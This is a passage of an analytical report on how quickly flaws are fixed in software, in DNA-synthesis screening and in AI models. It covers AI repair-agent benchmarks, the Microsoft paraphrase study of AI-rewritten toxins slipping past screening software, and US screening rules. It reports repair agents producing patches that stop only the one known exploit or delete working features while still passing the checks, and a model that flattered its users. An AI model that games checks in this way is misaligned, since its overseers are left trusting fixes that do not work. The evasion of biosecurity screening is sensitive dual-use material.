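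The advantage also ends early for any flaw whose patch is public, because attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves. As Lee's experiment shows, a weaker model can work from the patch. If a patch comes out on day 30 of a seven-month head start, machines that haven't installed it are exposed for up to the remaining six months. So early access helps most with software that updates itself, and with services that companies run themselves and can fix without shipping anything to customers.

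Who gets access matters too. Mozilla was not a Glasswing partner but got the model through an existing relationship with Anthropic, according to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026). Mozilla could assign more than 100 people to the fixes. A volunteer project with the same access but no extra people would mostly have ended up with a longer list of bugs to fix.

### Fixing flaws before release

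If a flaw is found before anyone has installed the product, no time is needed to install the fix. HAWK, for example, was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who issued a message or program and whether anyone has altered it. It was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

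The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

HAWK was easier to give up than most software because no product depended on it yet. Its designers lost years of work, but nobody had to find affected machines, test an update or schedule downtime. If HAWK had already been in browsers, payment systems and the chips of devices that can't be updated, the same discovery would have started years of replacement work while the attack was public. In Rescorla's inequality, *C*(public) is close to zero for an unused design, so even a small chance that an attacker would find the flaw justifies publishing it.

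Ordinary programs can get part of the same benefit. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and fixed it before the faulty version came out. Mozilla said in May that it planned to scan each change to Firefox as programmers submit it. Catching flaws this early would let fewer new ones into released software, without showing attackers anything they could use against it. It wouldn't remove flaws already in old code, though, and one of the serious flaws that the AI scans found in Firefox had been there for 20 years.

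## Can AI-written fixes close the gap?

When software already in use has a flaw, an AI agent can now write a patch for a few dollars. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) spent about $6,500 on 2,343 attempts by 11 agents, an average of $2.77 each. How much this helps depends on how many patches are correct and how much of the delay in fixing flaws comes from writing the patches.

### How automated repair works

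A repair agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. It first reproduces the flaw by building the program and running it on an input known to trigger the flaw. For C and C++ programs, it usually adds a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory and lists the functions then running. The agent then looks for the cause, changes the code and rebuilds the program. It reruns the input, which should no longer trigger the flaw, and the project's test suite, which should still pass. If either check fails, the agent tries again. Once both pass, a person usually reviews the patch.

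CodeMender, Google DeepMind's repair agent, follows this pattern with extra tools. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes how it uses a debugger and a code browser to trace a crash to its cause, and a second model to compare the old and new code for unintended changes. In one case, the crash report showed a program writing past the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested XML elements.

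### Stopping the exploit without removing the flaw

Rerunning an exploit shows only that one particular attack no longer works. Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. When a program calls a function with 15 or more arguments (the values passed to it), mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. A wrong number in one condition made the compiler skip this step in a particular case with exactly 15 arguments. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it should not have.

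The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash happened, to make sure the first argument was a list. This stopped the known exploit, but other functions could still crash in the same way. And if the first argument was a list, the program silently used that list's contents in place of the real arguments.

### What the benchmarks show

In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems had to find and patch flaws on their own. The organisers planted 70 flaws in 53 projects with about 54 million lines of code, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), and gave each system 6 or 12 hours per project. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and language models, or just under $1,000 per team per project. *ATLANTIS* (2025) reports that the winning system, Atlantis,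 found 43 flaws and correctly patched 31 of them (72%). Besides the planted flaws, the teams found 25 real ones and patched 12 of them, according to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026).

Scores have risen since, but they depend heavily on how a benchmark checks the patches. SEC-bench has 300 tasks and checks the patch for each by rerunning a single exploit. When Shen and colleagues tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex on it with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, 97.3% of the patches passed. They suspected that agents were partly recalling published fixes, because on average 25% of the patches from three agents closely resembled the developers' own. The share was 11% when the models saw only the faulty code. This is weak evidence of recall, since an agent that can study the whole project is also more likely to work out the right fix, which often looks like the developer's.

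In response, Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. They then moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorized patch would no longer fit. A patch has to stop many variants of the exploit, typically a few dozen. It also has to pass the project's tests and produce the same output on harmless inputs as a reference patch that the researchers checked by hand.

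| Agent | Stops the known exploit | Stops its variants too | Keeps the program's behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis with both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

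Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the known exploit but failed a later check, 41 added a check near the crash, as the mruby patch did. Other agents removed working features. One stopped an overflow in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by deleting the block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 per task to $25, Codex's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. All 11 agents failed on 67 of the tasks.

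PatchBench is deliberately hard, so 59% is probably too low for flaws in general. Human patches aren't perfect either. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's abilities in vulnerability research, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. However, a manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every PatchBench check still left part of the flaw's cause in place.

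Other benchmarks give results between these extremes. On PatchEval, which uses real published vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81–84%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, fixed 80%. *CWE-bench* (2026) set out to test defence instead of exploitation, and Google DeepMind reports that three models scored between 66% and 71% on CWE-Bench v2. A check can also be too strict. AutoPatchBench (2025), which has 136 tasks, compares what happens inside individual functions before and after a patch. Shen and colleagues object that this may reject good patches, because two programs can behave identically through different intermediate steps.

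The lowest scores come from research by the password-manager company 1Password. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write more than 6,000 patches for six recent flaws, including ones in Chrome and the Linux kernel. They found that 54% of the patches failed to fix the flaw, added a new one, or both. Another 20% fixed the flaw but changed the program's logic. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* puts the share of clean fixes at 26%.

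That 26% is not a fair estimate of what a careful team could achieve. The researchers chose flaws that needed complex patches and deliberately put wrong information in some prompts. In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, 1Password acknowledges feedback that its cost limits and default settings may have limited the tools' performance. The same two models also did most of the grading.

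### Is patching ahead of discovery?

The 97% score on SEC-bench can't be compared directly with the lower scores in discovery, because the agents get different amounts of help. A SEC-bench agent receives a working exploit, the crash report and the commands for building and testing the program. An agent on CyberGym, the Berkeley benchmark described earlier, works from a description of the flaw. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on that test, according to SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*. In a real search, the agent gets neither an exploit nor a description.

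BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark, makes the comparison fairer by scoring detection, exploitation and patching on the same systems, though each patching task starts with a known flaw. In the AI Cyber Challenge, each system had to find a flaw before it could patch it. Patching trailed detection. One system, Atlantis, fixed 72% of the planted flaws it found, and the teams together fixed 48% of the real ones.

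Lbath and colleagues reach the same conclusion from dated results on real software. AI agents were finding flaws without human help by June 2025 and patching them by October. Their findings were as reliable as an expert's by August 2025, but their patches didn't reach that standard until September 2026. This 13-month gap may be exaggerated, because few developers publish how often their patches are correct.

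Hints can mislead a repair agent. A crash report shows where the program failed, which can draw the agent away from the cause. For 92 flaws in SEC-bench, the developers' patches were outside the functions listed in the crash report, but 64% of Codex's patches for those flaws changed a listed function. The 1Password study found that wrong guidance made successful patches much rarer, while fuller prompts made them more common. If an AI scanner's report misidentifies the cause of a flaw, a repair agent that reads it may fix the wrong thing.

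### What maintainers accept

In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, including one with 4.5 million lines of code. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches maintainers rejected. They also used CodeMender to add automatic size checks to parts of libwebp, an image library. Those checks would have stopped attackers from exploiting an overflow they once used to break into iPhones, as well as most other overflows in the same code.

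In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its long-running fuzzing service. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), CodeMender now tries to write a patch when OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ project. A Google engineer reviews each patch before the maintainers see it, and projects that restrict AI-written code receive none. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google also offers CodeMender to companies as a managed service that runs exploits in the customer's own test environment. CodeMender's preview was for testing only, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*.

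Acceptance figures are better for Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI's models and engineers from Trail of Bits help open-source projects. In June 2026, Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 64 public pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and 37 merged patches. Lbath and colleagues later put the share of patches merged at 69%. They also report that maintainers accepted every fix submitted by PortGPT, an agent that adapts existing Linux patches to older versions of the kernel. Adapting a patch is easier than writing one, since somebody has already worked out the fix.

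By November, maintainers had nevertheless fixed only 506 (24%) of the 2,118 flaws reported through Patch the Planet. If each merged patch fixed one reported flaw, at most about 730 reports could have come with a patch. A high acceptance rate for patches is therefore a poor guide to the backlog when most reports arrive without one. The rate also reflects the work of the engineers who check patches before sending them.

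### How much time does an instant fix save?

Suppose a flaw takes 60 days to get from a report to the last affected machine, and writing the fix takes 5 of them. If AI writes the fix instantly, the other 55 days remain, and the total falls by 8%. In general, if a stage takes a share *s* of the total time and AI makes it *m* times as fast, the total falls by

*s* × (1 − 1/*m*),

which can never exceed *s*. The invented figures below show what happens when other stages speed up too.

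| Stage | Days now | With an instant fix | With faster triage and testing as well | With faster installation as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Writing the fix | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review and testing | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting for a release | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Installation | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 55 | 43 | 23 |
| Reduction | | 8% | 28% | 62% |

Up to the release of the patch, real records look much like the second column. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws from independent researchers to vendors. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, and it did not visibly improve once AI agents could write patches. Chrome's median did fall, from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 in 2026.

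But the number of days isn't the only thing that matters. Writing the fix may take 5 of the 60 days and still take most of the maintainer's working hours, and those hours limit how many flaws a team can fix. Suppose each flaw needs 4 hours of triage, 12 hours to write the fix and 4 hours of testing and release work. An AI agent now proposes a patch, the maintainer spends *r* hours reviewing it, and it is correct with probability *p*. If it's wrong, the maintainer writes the fix as before. The hours per flaw are then

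8 + *r* + 12(1 − *p*).

The table shows how many flaws the team can fix at the success rates from PatchBench and the 1Password study, compared with before, when it needed 20 hours for each flaw.

| Share of AI patches that are correct | Output if review takes 2 hours | Output if review takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 59% | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 26% | 1.1 times | 0.9 times |

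The AI patches save work only if *r* is less than 12*p*, which is about 7 hours when *p* is 59% and 3 hours when it is 26%. This explains why free patches can leave maintainers worse off. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many open-source developers have received many AI patches that took more effort to review than they were worth.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong patch. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, by Team Atlanta, which developed Atlantis, reports that about 20% of the patches from even the best of the newer agents it tested passed all automated checks but were wrong. Even perfect patches that needed no review would raise output only 2.5-fold in this example, because triage and testing would still take 8 hours. It would take a 6.6-fold increase to stop Anthropic's open-source backlog from growing.

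### Speeding up triage and testing

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* gives the most detailed published account of AI in the other stages. It describes a security drive across the company's own systems that involved more than 250 people. OpenAI reports that its agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates. When the agents assigned findings to the teams responsible, 90.6% of the assignments were accepted. They also tried to reproduce findings in running copies of the software and succeeded with 19.5%, after which the false-positive rate was 0.81%. OpenAI didn't publish how long any stage took before or after, so the time saved is unknown.

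AI wrote all the fixes, and OpenAI's engineers later had to roll back only 0.53% of them. This low rate mainly shows that the patches rarely broke anything noticeable, though Lbath and colleagues treat it as evidence of expert-level patching. Engineers would not roll back a patch like the one for mruby, which stops the known attack but leaves the flaw in place. OpenAI also found that some patches were in its code but had not reached all of its machines.

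Good triage may make a fix more likely as well as faster. Lbath and colleagues report that by November, maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that an outside firm had reviewed for Anthropic, but only 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. The two groups probably also differ in age and severity, so we can't attribute the whole difference to review. Proof that a flaw is real isn't always enough to get it fixed. OSS-Fuzz supplies a triggering input with its reports, and developers fixed 71% of the reported flaws within 90 days, compared with 26% for syzbot, a similar service for the Linux kernel.

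Testing a patch requires a working copy of the program with all its supporting services, which can take longer to build than the patch takes to write. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber helped set up a testing lab for the project in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimated that the work would ordinarily take at least several weeks. Engineers used the lab to look for flaws, but checking a patch requires much of the same equipment.

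A company can fix flaws very quickly when it controls every stage of the process. According to OpenAI's *Defense Factory Playbook*, the financial software firm Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days, with agents finding, confirming and patching the flaws and people reviewing each change. Like the companies that used Claude Security, Ramp was fixing its own code.

### Installing fixes automatically

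Installation takes half of the 60 days in the example, and the best-tested way to shorten it is silent updates, which install without asking the user and don't require AI. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates took 27 days to patch half of the machines, while manual updates took 41. That 14-day difference is almost three times what an instant fix would save in the example.

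Automatic updates can also go wrong. Many projects use bots that propose an update whenever a component the project depends on gets a security fix. Projects accepted 65% of these updates, and 3% broke the build, so the project no longer compiled. A company that took 500 such updates a year would have about 15 broken builds, though its developers would at least notice them before shipping.

Mistakes that leave the program running are harder to catch. When Shen and colleagues dropped their comparison of outputs and kept every other check, the average score on PatchBench rose by 8.1 percentage points. The extra patches passed all the exploit and unit tests but changed what the program did with harmless input. Shen and colleagues examined all 18 such patches from Codex and found that none properly fixed the flaw. An automatic updater could deliver a patch like this to every machine at once. A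 company can limit the damage by updating a few machines first, but waiting to see whether they still work uses up some of the time saved.

A network filter may be the only quick protection for machines that nobody can update. In *REFN*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write rules that block attacks at the router before they reach a vulnerable device. Larger models collect examples from vulnerability databases and past fixes. During training, the smaller model writes filters, and software tests each one on a mixture of attacks and ordinary traffic. The training rewards filters that block the attacks and let everything else through.

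Yu and colleagues tested REFN on 22 families of exploits and report a "mean time to patch" of 3.65 hours, compared with an average of more than 60 days for ordinary patching. These figures aren't directly comparable, because REFN filters traffic and leaves the flaw in the device. An attacker who gets onto the local network by another route may still be able to use it. But if the filter worked, it could protect a device during nearly all of the 30 days that installation takes in the example. It would have to recognise attacks inside encrypted traffic, and Yu and colleagues assume that the router can either decrypt that traffic or detect an attack from the readable parts.

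## How large is the gap in biosecurity?

Some biosecurity flaws are in safeguards, such as software that fails to recognise an order for dangerous DNA, and engineers can patch these much as they patch a browser. The human body's susceptibility to a new virus has no such fix, so governments have to detect outbreaks early and then wait for vaccines and drugs. The best-documented safeguard flaw got its first patch within two weeks and a broader one within about nine months, while the main COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year.

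### How DNA suppliers screen orders

Companies such as Twist Bioscience make DNA to order from sequences that customers send in. Many suppliers first check who the customer is and use software to flag sequences similar to known toxins and pathogens. Tessa Alexanian, of the biosecurity non-profit IBBIS, told a Microsoft Research podcast that a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Screening therefore gives defenders a checkpoint that cybersecurity mostly lacks.

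Screening is weak because it relies on similarity. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its function depends largely on the shape the chain folds into. Very different chains can fold into similar shapes, so a harmful protein's sequence may not resemble anything on the list. Suppliers had already dealt with a milder version of this problem. Biologists often rewrite a gene's DNA to make it work better in another organism without changing the protein, so suppliers began comparing proteins as well as DNA.

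### The Paraphrase Project

In October 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could rewrite the proteins too. They produced thousands of versions of the poison ricin and asked two large suppliers, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test them, and the suppliers' software missed them.

Horvitz and Wittmann told a few trusted contacts, including some in government, about their findings. They then worked privately with suppliers and makers of screening software, as researchers do in coordinated disclosure. The group extended the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. It ran more than 70,000 rewritten sequences through the software and made none of them in a laboratory.

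| Event | Date | Days since the first technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report on ricin | 27 October 2023 | 0 |
| First patch | one to two weeks after discovery | up to about 14 |
| Flaw and patches disclosed to the suppliers' consortium | about July 2024 | about 250–280 |
| Preprint | December 2024 | about 400–430 |
| Paper in *Science* | 2 October 2025 | 706 |

The first date comes from Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*, and most of the others come from the podcast, where Wittmann said that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work on the patches. The times differ because Wittmann and Microsoft count different things as a fix. The early patch dealt with ricin, and the group then had to find out whether it also worked for other proteins. A patch for ricin alone has the same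 weakness as a software patch that stops one known exploit but not related ones.

Before the upgrades, one tool flagged about 23% of the toxic variants, and detection of ricin variants sometimes fell to zero, according to Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After the upgrades, the average detection rate was 72%. Since the 23% describes a single tool, the average improvement may have been smaller than the two numbers suggest. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports a detection rate of 97% after the upgrades, but only for the variants most likely to work like the original protein.

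The 97% is the more useful figure if the group correctly identified which variants would work. It had to judge this from computer predictions of their shape. A later laboratory study using harmless stand-in proteins suggested that the AI tools it tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes the patched software. Even so, the patched software missed about 3% of the variants of most concern.

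The patch also didn't reach everyone. The group disclosed it through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 member companies and organisations in 10 countries. Suppliers outside the consortium didn't have this channel, and some don't screen orders at all. Ticong reports that "most" makers of screening software issued upgrades, which implies that at least one did not. Microsoft says the patches have been adopted globally, but doesn't give the share of suppliers that use them.

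A White House biosecurity official called the flaw the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, meaning a flaw that defenders hadn't known about. It doesn't meet Google's narrower definition, because no attack was known before the fix. The group handled publication differently from most software researchers. A 90-day deadline would have made the details public in late January 2024, about five months before the consortium's members heard of the flaw. IBBIS still holds the most sensitive material, including the rewritten sequences and the code, and reviews each request to see it. This arrangement has no end date, which makes sense when some suppliers may never install the fix, but it makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

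### How well the patch holds up

The same team later tested whether the patched software could recognise short pieces of the rewritten sequences. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 suspect sequences into about 700,000 fragments of 25 to 200 nucleotides (letters of DNA). They also cut up 1,036 harmless sequences to see how often the software raised false alarms.

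They scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines missed threats and false alarms:

MCC = (*tp* × *tn* − *fp* × *fn*) / √((*tp* + *fp*)(*tp* + *fn*)(*tn* + *fp*)(*tn* + *fn*)).

Here *tp* and *tn* are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool judged correctly, *fp* is the number of false alarms, and *fn* is the number of missed threats. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. If a tool judges 90 of 100 dangerous sequences and 90 of 100 harmless ones correctly, it scores (8,100 − 100)/10,000, or 0.8. With 75 correct in each group, it scores 0.5.

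Two of the four tools still worked well on fragments of 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed many threats and one raised many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. Scores at this length ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a supplier's protection depends heavily on which tool it uses.

The test was easier than real screening in one respect. Wittmann and colleagues included only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length. The results show that cutting up a recognisable sequence doesn't hide it from the better tools, but they don't cover the variants that escaped detection at full length.

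Biosecurity has a triage problem too, so software makers can't fix the remaining misses just by making their tools more sensitive. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders, one of which is dangerous. A false-alarm rate of 1% would give its staff about 1,000 harmless orders to investigate. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a link to a pathogen or toxin.

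A more lasting fix would be software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, because only a small fraction of possible proteins can function and models can learn what those have in common. Wittmann and colleagues report that no such tool is ready for use, and doubt that 50 nucleotides alone always contain enough information. They think current AI design tools are largely unable to make working proteins different enough to evade the patched software. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity policy at Twist and chairs the consortium, wants the original test repeated every six months, because the AI tools in it were already two years old when the results were published.

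### How long the rules take

A patch to screening software protects the public only if suppliers screen orders. The US government has spent 16 years moving from recommending screening to requiring it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) covers the steps up to 2025.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The government issues voluntary guidance |
| 2023 | It revises the guidance |
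| April 2024 | A White House framework makes screening a condition of federal research funding |
| May 2025 | An executive order calls for a replacement within 90 days |
| 13 October 2026 | Tighter standards in the 2024 framework were due to start |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues the replacement |
| October 2027 | The replacement takes full effect |

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the replacement came 15 months late. The delay also held up a lower screening threshold. The 2024 framework asked suppliers to screen orders of 200 nucleotides or more and planned to lower the threshold to 50 in October 2026. The new policy also uses 50, but does not take full effect until October 2027. Members of the suppliers' consortium had the AI patches in about July 2024, some 39 months earlier.

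The new policy is much stricter than the old one. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified. NIST will also run mock attacks on suppliers, which until now have mostly attested to their own compliance. New benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in the lab, must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

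However, privately funded laboratories and companies are exempt, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the rules. NTI wants lawmakers to merge the bills and pass the result early in 2027. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), whose signatories include scientists and former White House officials, also calls for mandatory screening.

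王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further criticism from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves a loophole for buyers who split their orders among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the policy real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to carry it out on time. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", so the October 2027 date could slip too.

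The UK published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, as the advocacy group ARI (2026) noted in January, but the law will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that all these efforts still concentrate on lists of known pathogens, an approach that AI design tools undermine.

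American rules may affect suppliers elsewhere even without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the US market. This incentive is weaker for companies with few American customers, which may be the companies that most need it.

### How long a vaccine takes

If a dangerous pathogen spreads anyway, or emerges naturally, people need protection from the disease itself. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the UK became the first country to authorise the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. That was very fast for a vaccine, but slow compared with even the broader screening patch.

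The 100 Days Mission is an international plan to cut this time by more than two thirds. CEPI's *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security* describes the aim as delivering tests, vaccines and treatments within 100 days of a global health emergency being declared. As with time to exploit, the result depends on the start date chosen. The World Health Organization declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020, so by this measure the vaccine took 307 days. To meet the target, regulators would have had to authorise it by 9 May.

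Most of the time saved has to come from work done before an outbreak, such as testing vaccines against related viruses and preparing factories and clinical trials. The latest progress review, IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (January 2026), finds that research funding has fallen for most pathogens and types of product. Most candidate products are stuck at Phase 1, the first small trials in people. Treatments are in the worst position, with less money and fewer candidates in development. Funding for platform technologies, which let developers adapt one vaccine design to many pathogens, has held up better but depends heavily on the US government.

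IPPS's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) adds that outbreaks in 2025, including mpox, Ebola and measles, exposed persistent weaknesses in detection, coordination and access. Detection matters because the 100 days start only once somebody recognises the emergency. Measles has had an effective vaccine for decades, so its outbreaks also show that a fix can exist long before everyone receives it. We can't tell from these findings how long the next vaccine would take, but they give little reason to expect it within 100 days.

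### What AI adds on the attacker's side

The screening study tested whether AI can disguise a dangerous sequence. The best evidence on whether AI can help an unskilled person do the laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They had up to 39 sessions in a real laboratory.

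In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. Cheating is unlikely to have hidden an effect, because only four people in the internet group reported using AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

But so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large benefit. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of finding a difference only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. A smaller benefit is still possible, since the pooled results for individual tasks suggest that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence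 that they gave no help. It didn't measure how much AI helps people who already have laboratory training.

Evidence on newer models comes largely from the companies that make them. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower risk threshold, for help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Unlike a trial, a company's judgement about a threshold also doesn't show how many more people would succeed with the model's help.

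### Which software measures carry over

| Measure | DNA screening | Vaccines and drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to fix | Known for one flaw | Known for past outbreaks, from genome to authorisation |
| Coverage | No full count of suppliers that screen | Vaccination records |
| Backlog | No data | Diseases without a vaccine, though the next threat may not be among them |
| Time to exploit | No data | Not meaningful for natural outbreaks |

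Time from report to fix is the measure that applies best to biosecurity, but one flaw isn't enough to calculate a median or a survival curve. Screening has no public catalogue like CVE, so nobody outside the field can count the known flaws or see which ones remain open. Measuring time to exploit would require records of attackers using such flaws, and no public dataset contains any. The lack of records could mean that nobody has tried to exploit these flaws or that attempts went unnoticed.

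If 80% of DNA suppliers screen their orders, a determined buyer can still look for one that doesn't, and the harm may fall on people who have never dealt with any supplier. Coverage therefore means something different here than it does for software patches, which make the companies that install them safer. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes two targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa also want to keep attackers from working out which suppliers would let an order through.

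That last aim conflicts with measurement. Researchers can track software patching because companies such as Qualys publish detailed counts, but a public list of suppliers that failed a screening test would show attackers where to order. The new US policy may offer a compromise. Suppliers must report flagged orders and keep screening records for at least eight years, and the government will publish a list of suppliers that meet its standards, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST could publish overall detection rates from its mock attacks without naming the suppliers that did badly.

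Few people are also available to fix flaws. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. Mozilla assigned more than twice as many people to the flaws that AI found in Firefox, though not all full-time. The screening field has coped with one publicly known AI-enabled flaw at a time, and nobody has tested how it would handle dozens at once.

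## How fast are flaws in AI systems themselves found and fixed?

A flaw in an AI model is a tendency to behave in ways that can cause harm, such as deceiving users, flattering them or helping with dangerous requests. Developers can withdraw a faulty model in about a day, which is faster than most organisations patch a server. Showing that the next version no longer has the flaw is much harder. AI agents have become good at reducing flaws that people already know how to measure, but there is little evidence that they can reduce other flaws.

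### Kinds of fix

The quickest way to fix a flaw is to leave the model unchanged and either edit its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) or add a filter that blocks certain requests and answers. Withdrawing a version takes a little longer and works only if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Retraining changes the model itself. New company procedures and laws mainly make it less likely that the next flaw will reach the public.

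| Fix | Time taken in a known case |
|---|---|
| New instructions or a filter | Hours: OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on the day it recognised that the model was flattering users |
| Withdrawing a version | About 24 hours for the same model |
| Retraining | About 60 hours for an AI agent to find suitable training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, not counting review and release |
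| New company procedure | Four months from the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's procedures of November 2026 |
| New law | Over four years from the proposal of the EU's AI Act (April 2021) to its first duties for developers of general-purpose models (August 2025) |

### Why a fix is hard to verify

A programmer who fixes a browser bug can point to the lines that changed. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight contains the mistake, so developers have to judge a fix by testing how the model behaves before and after the change.

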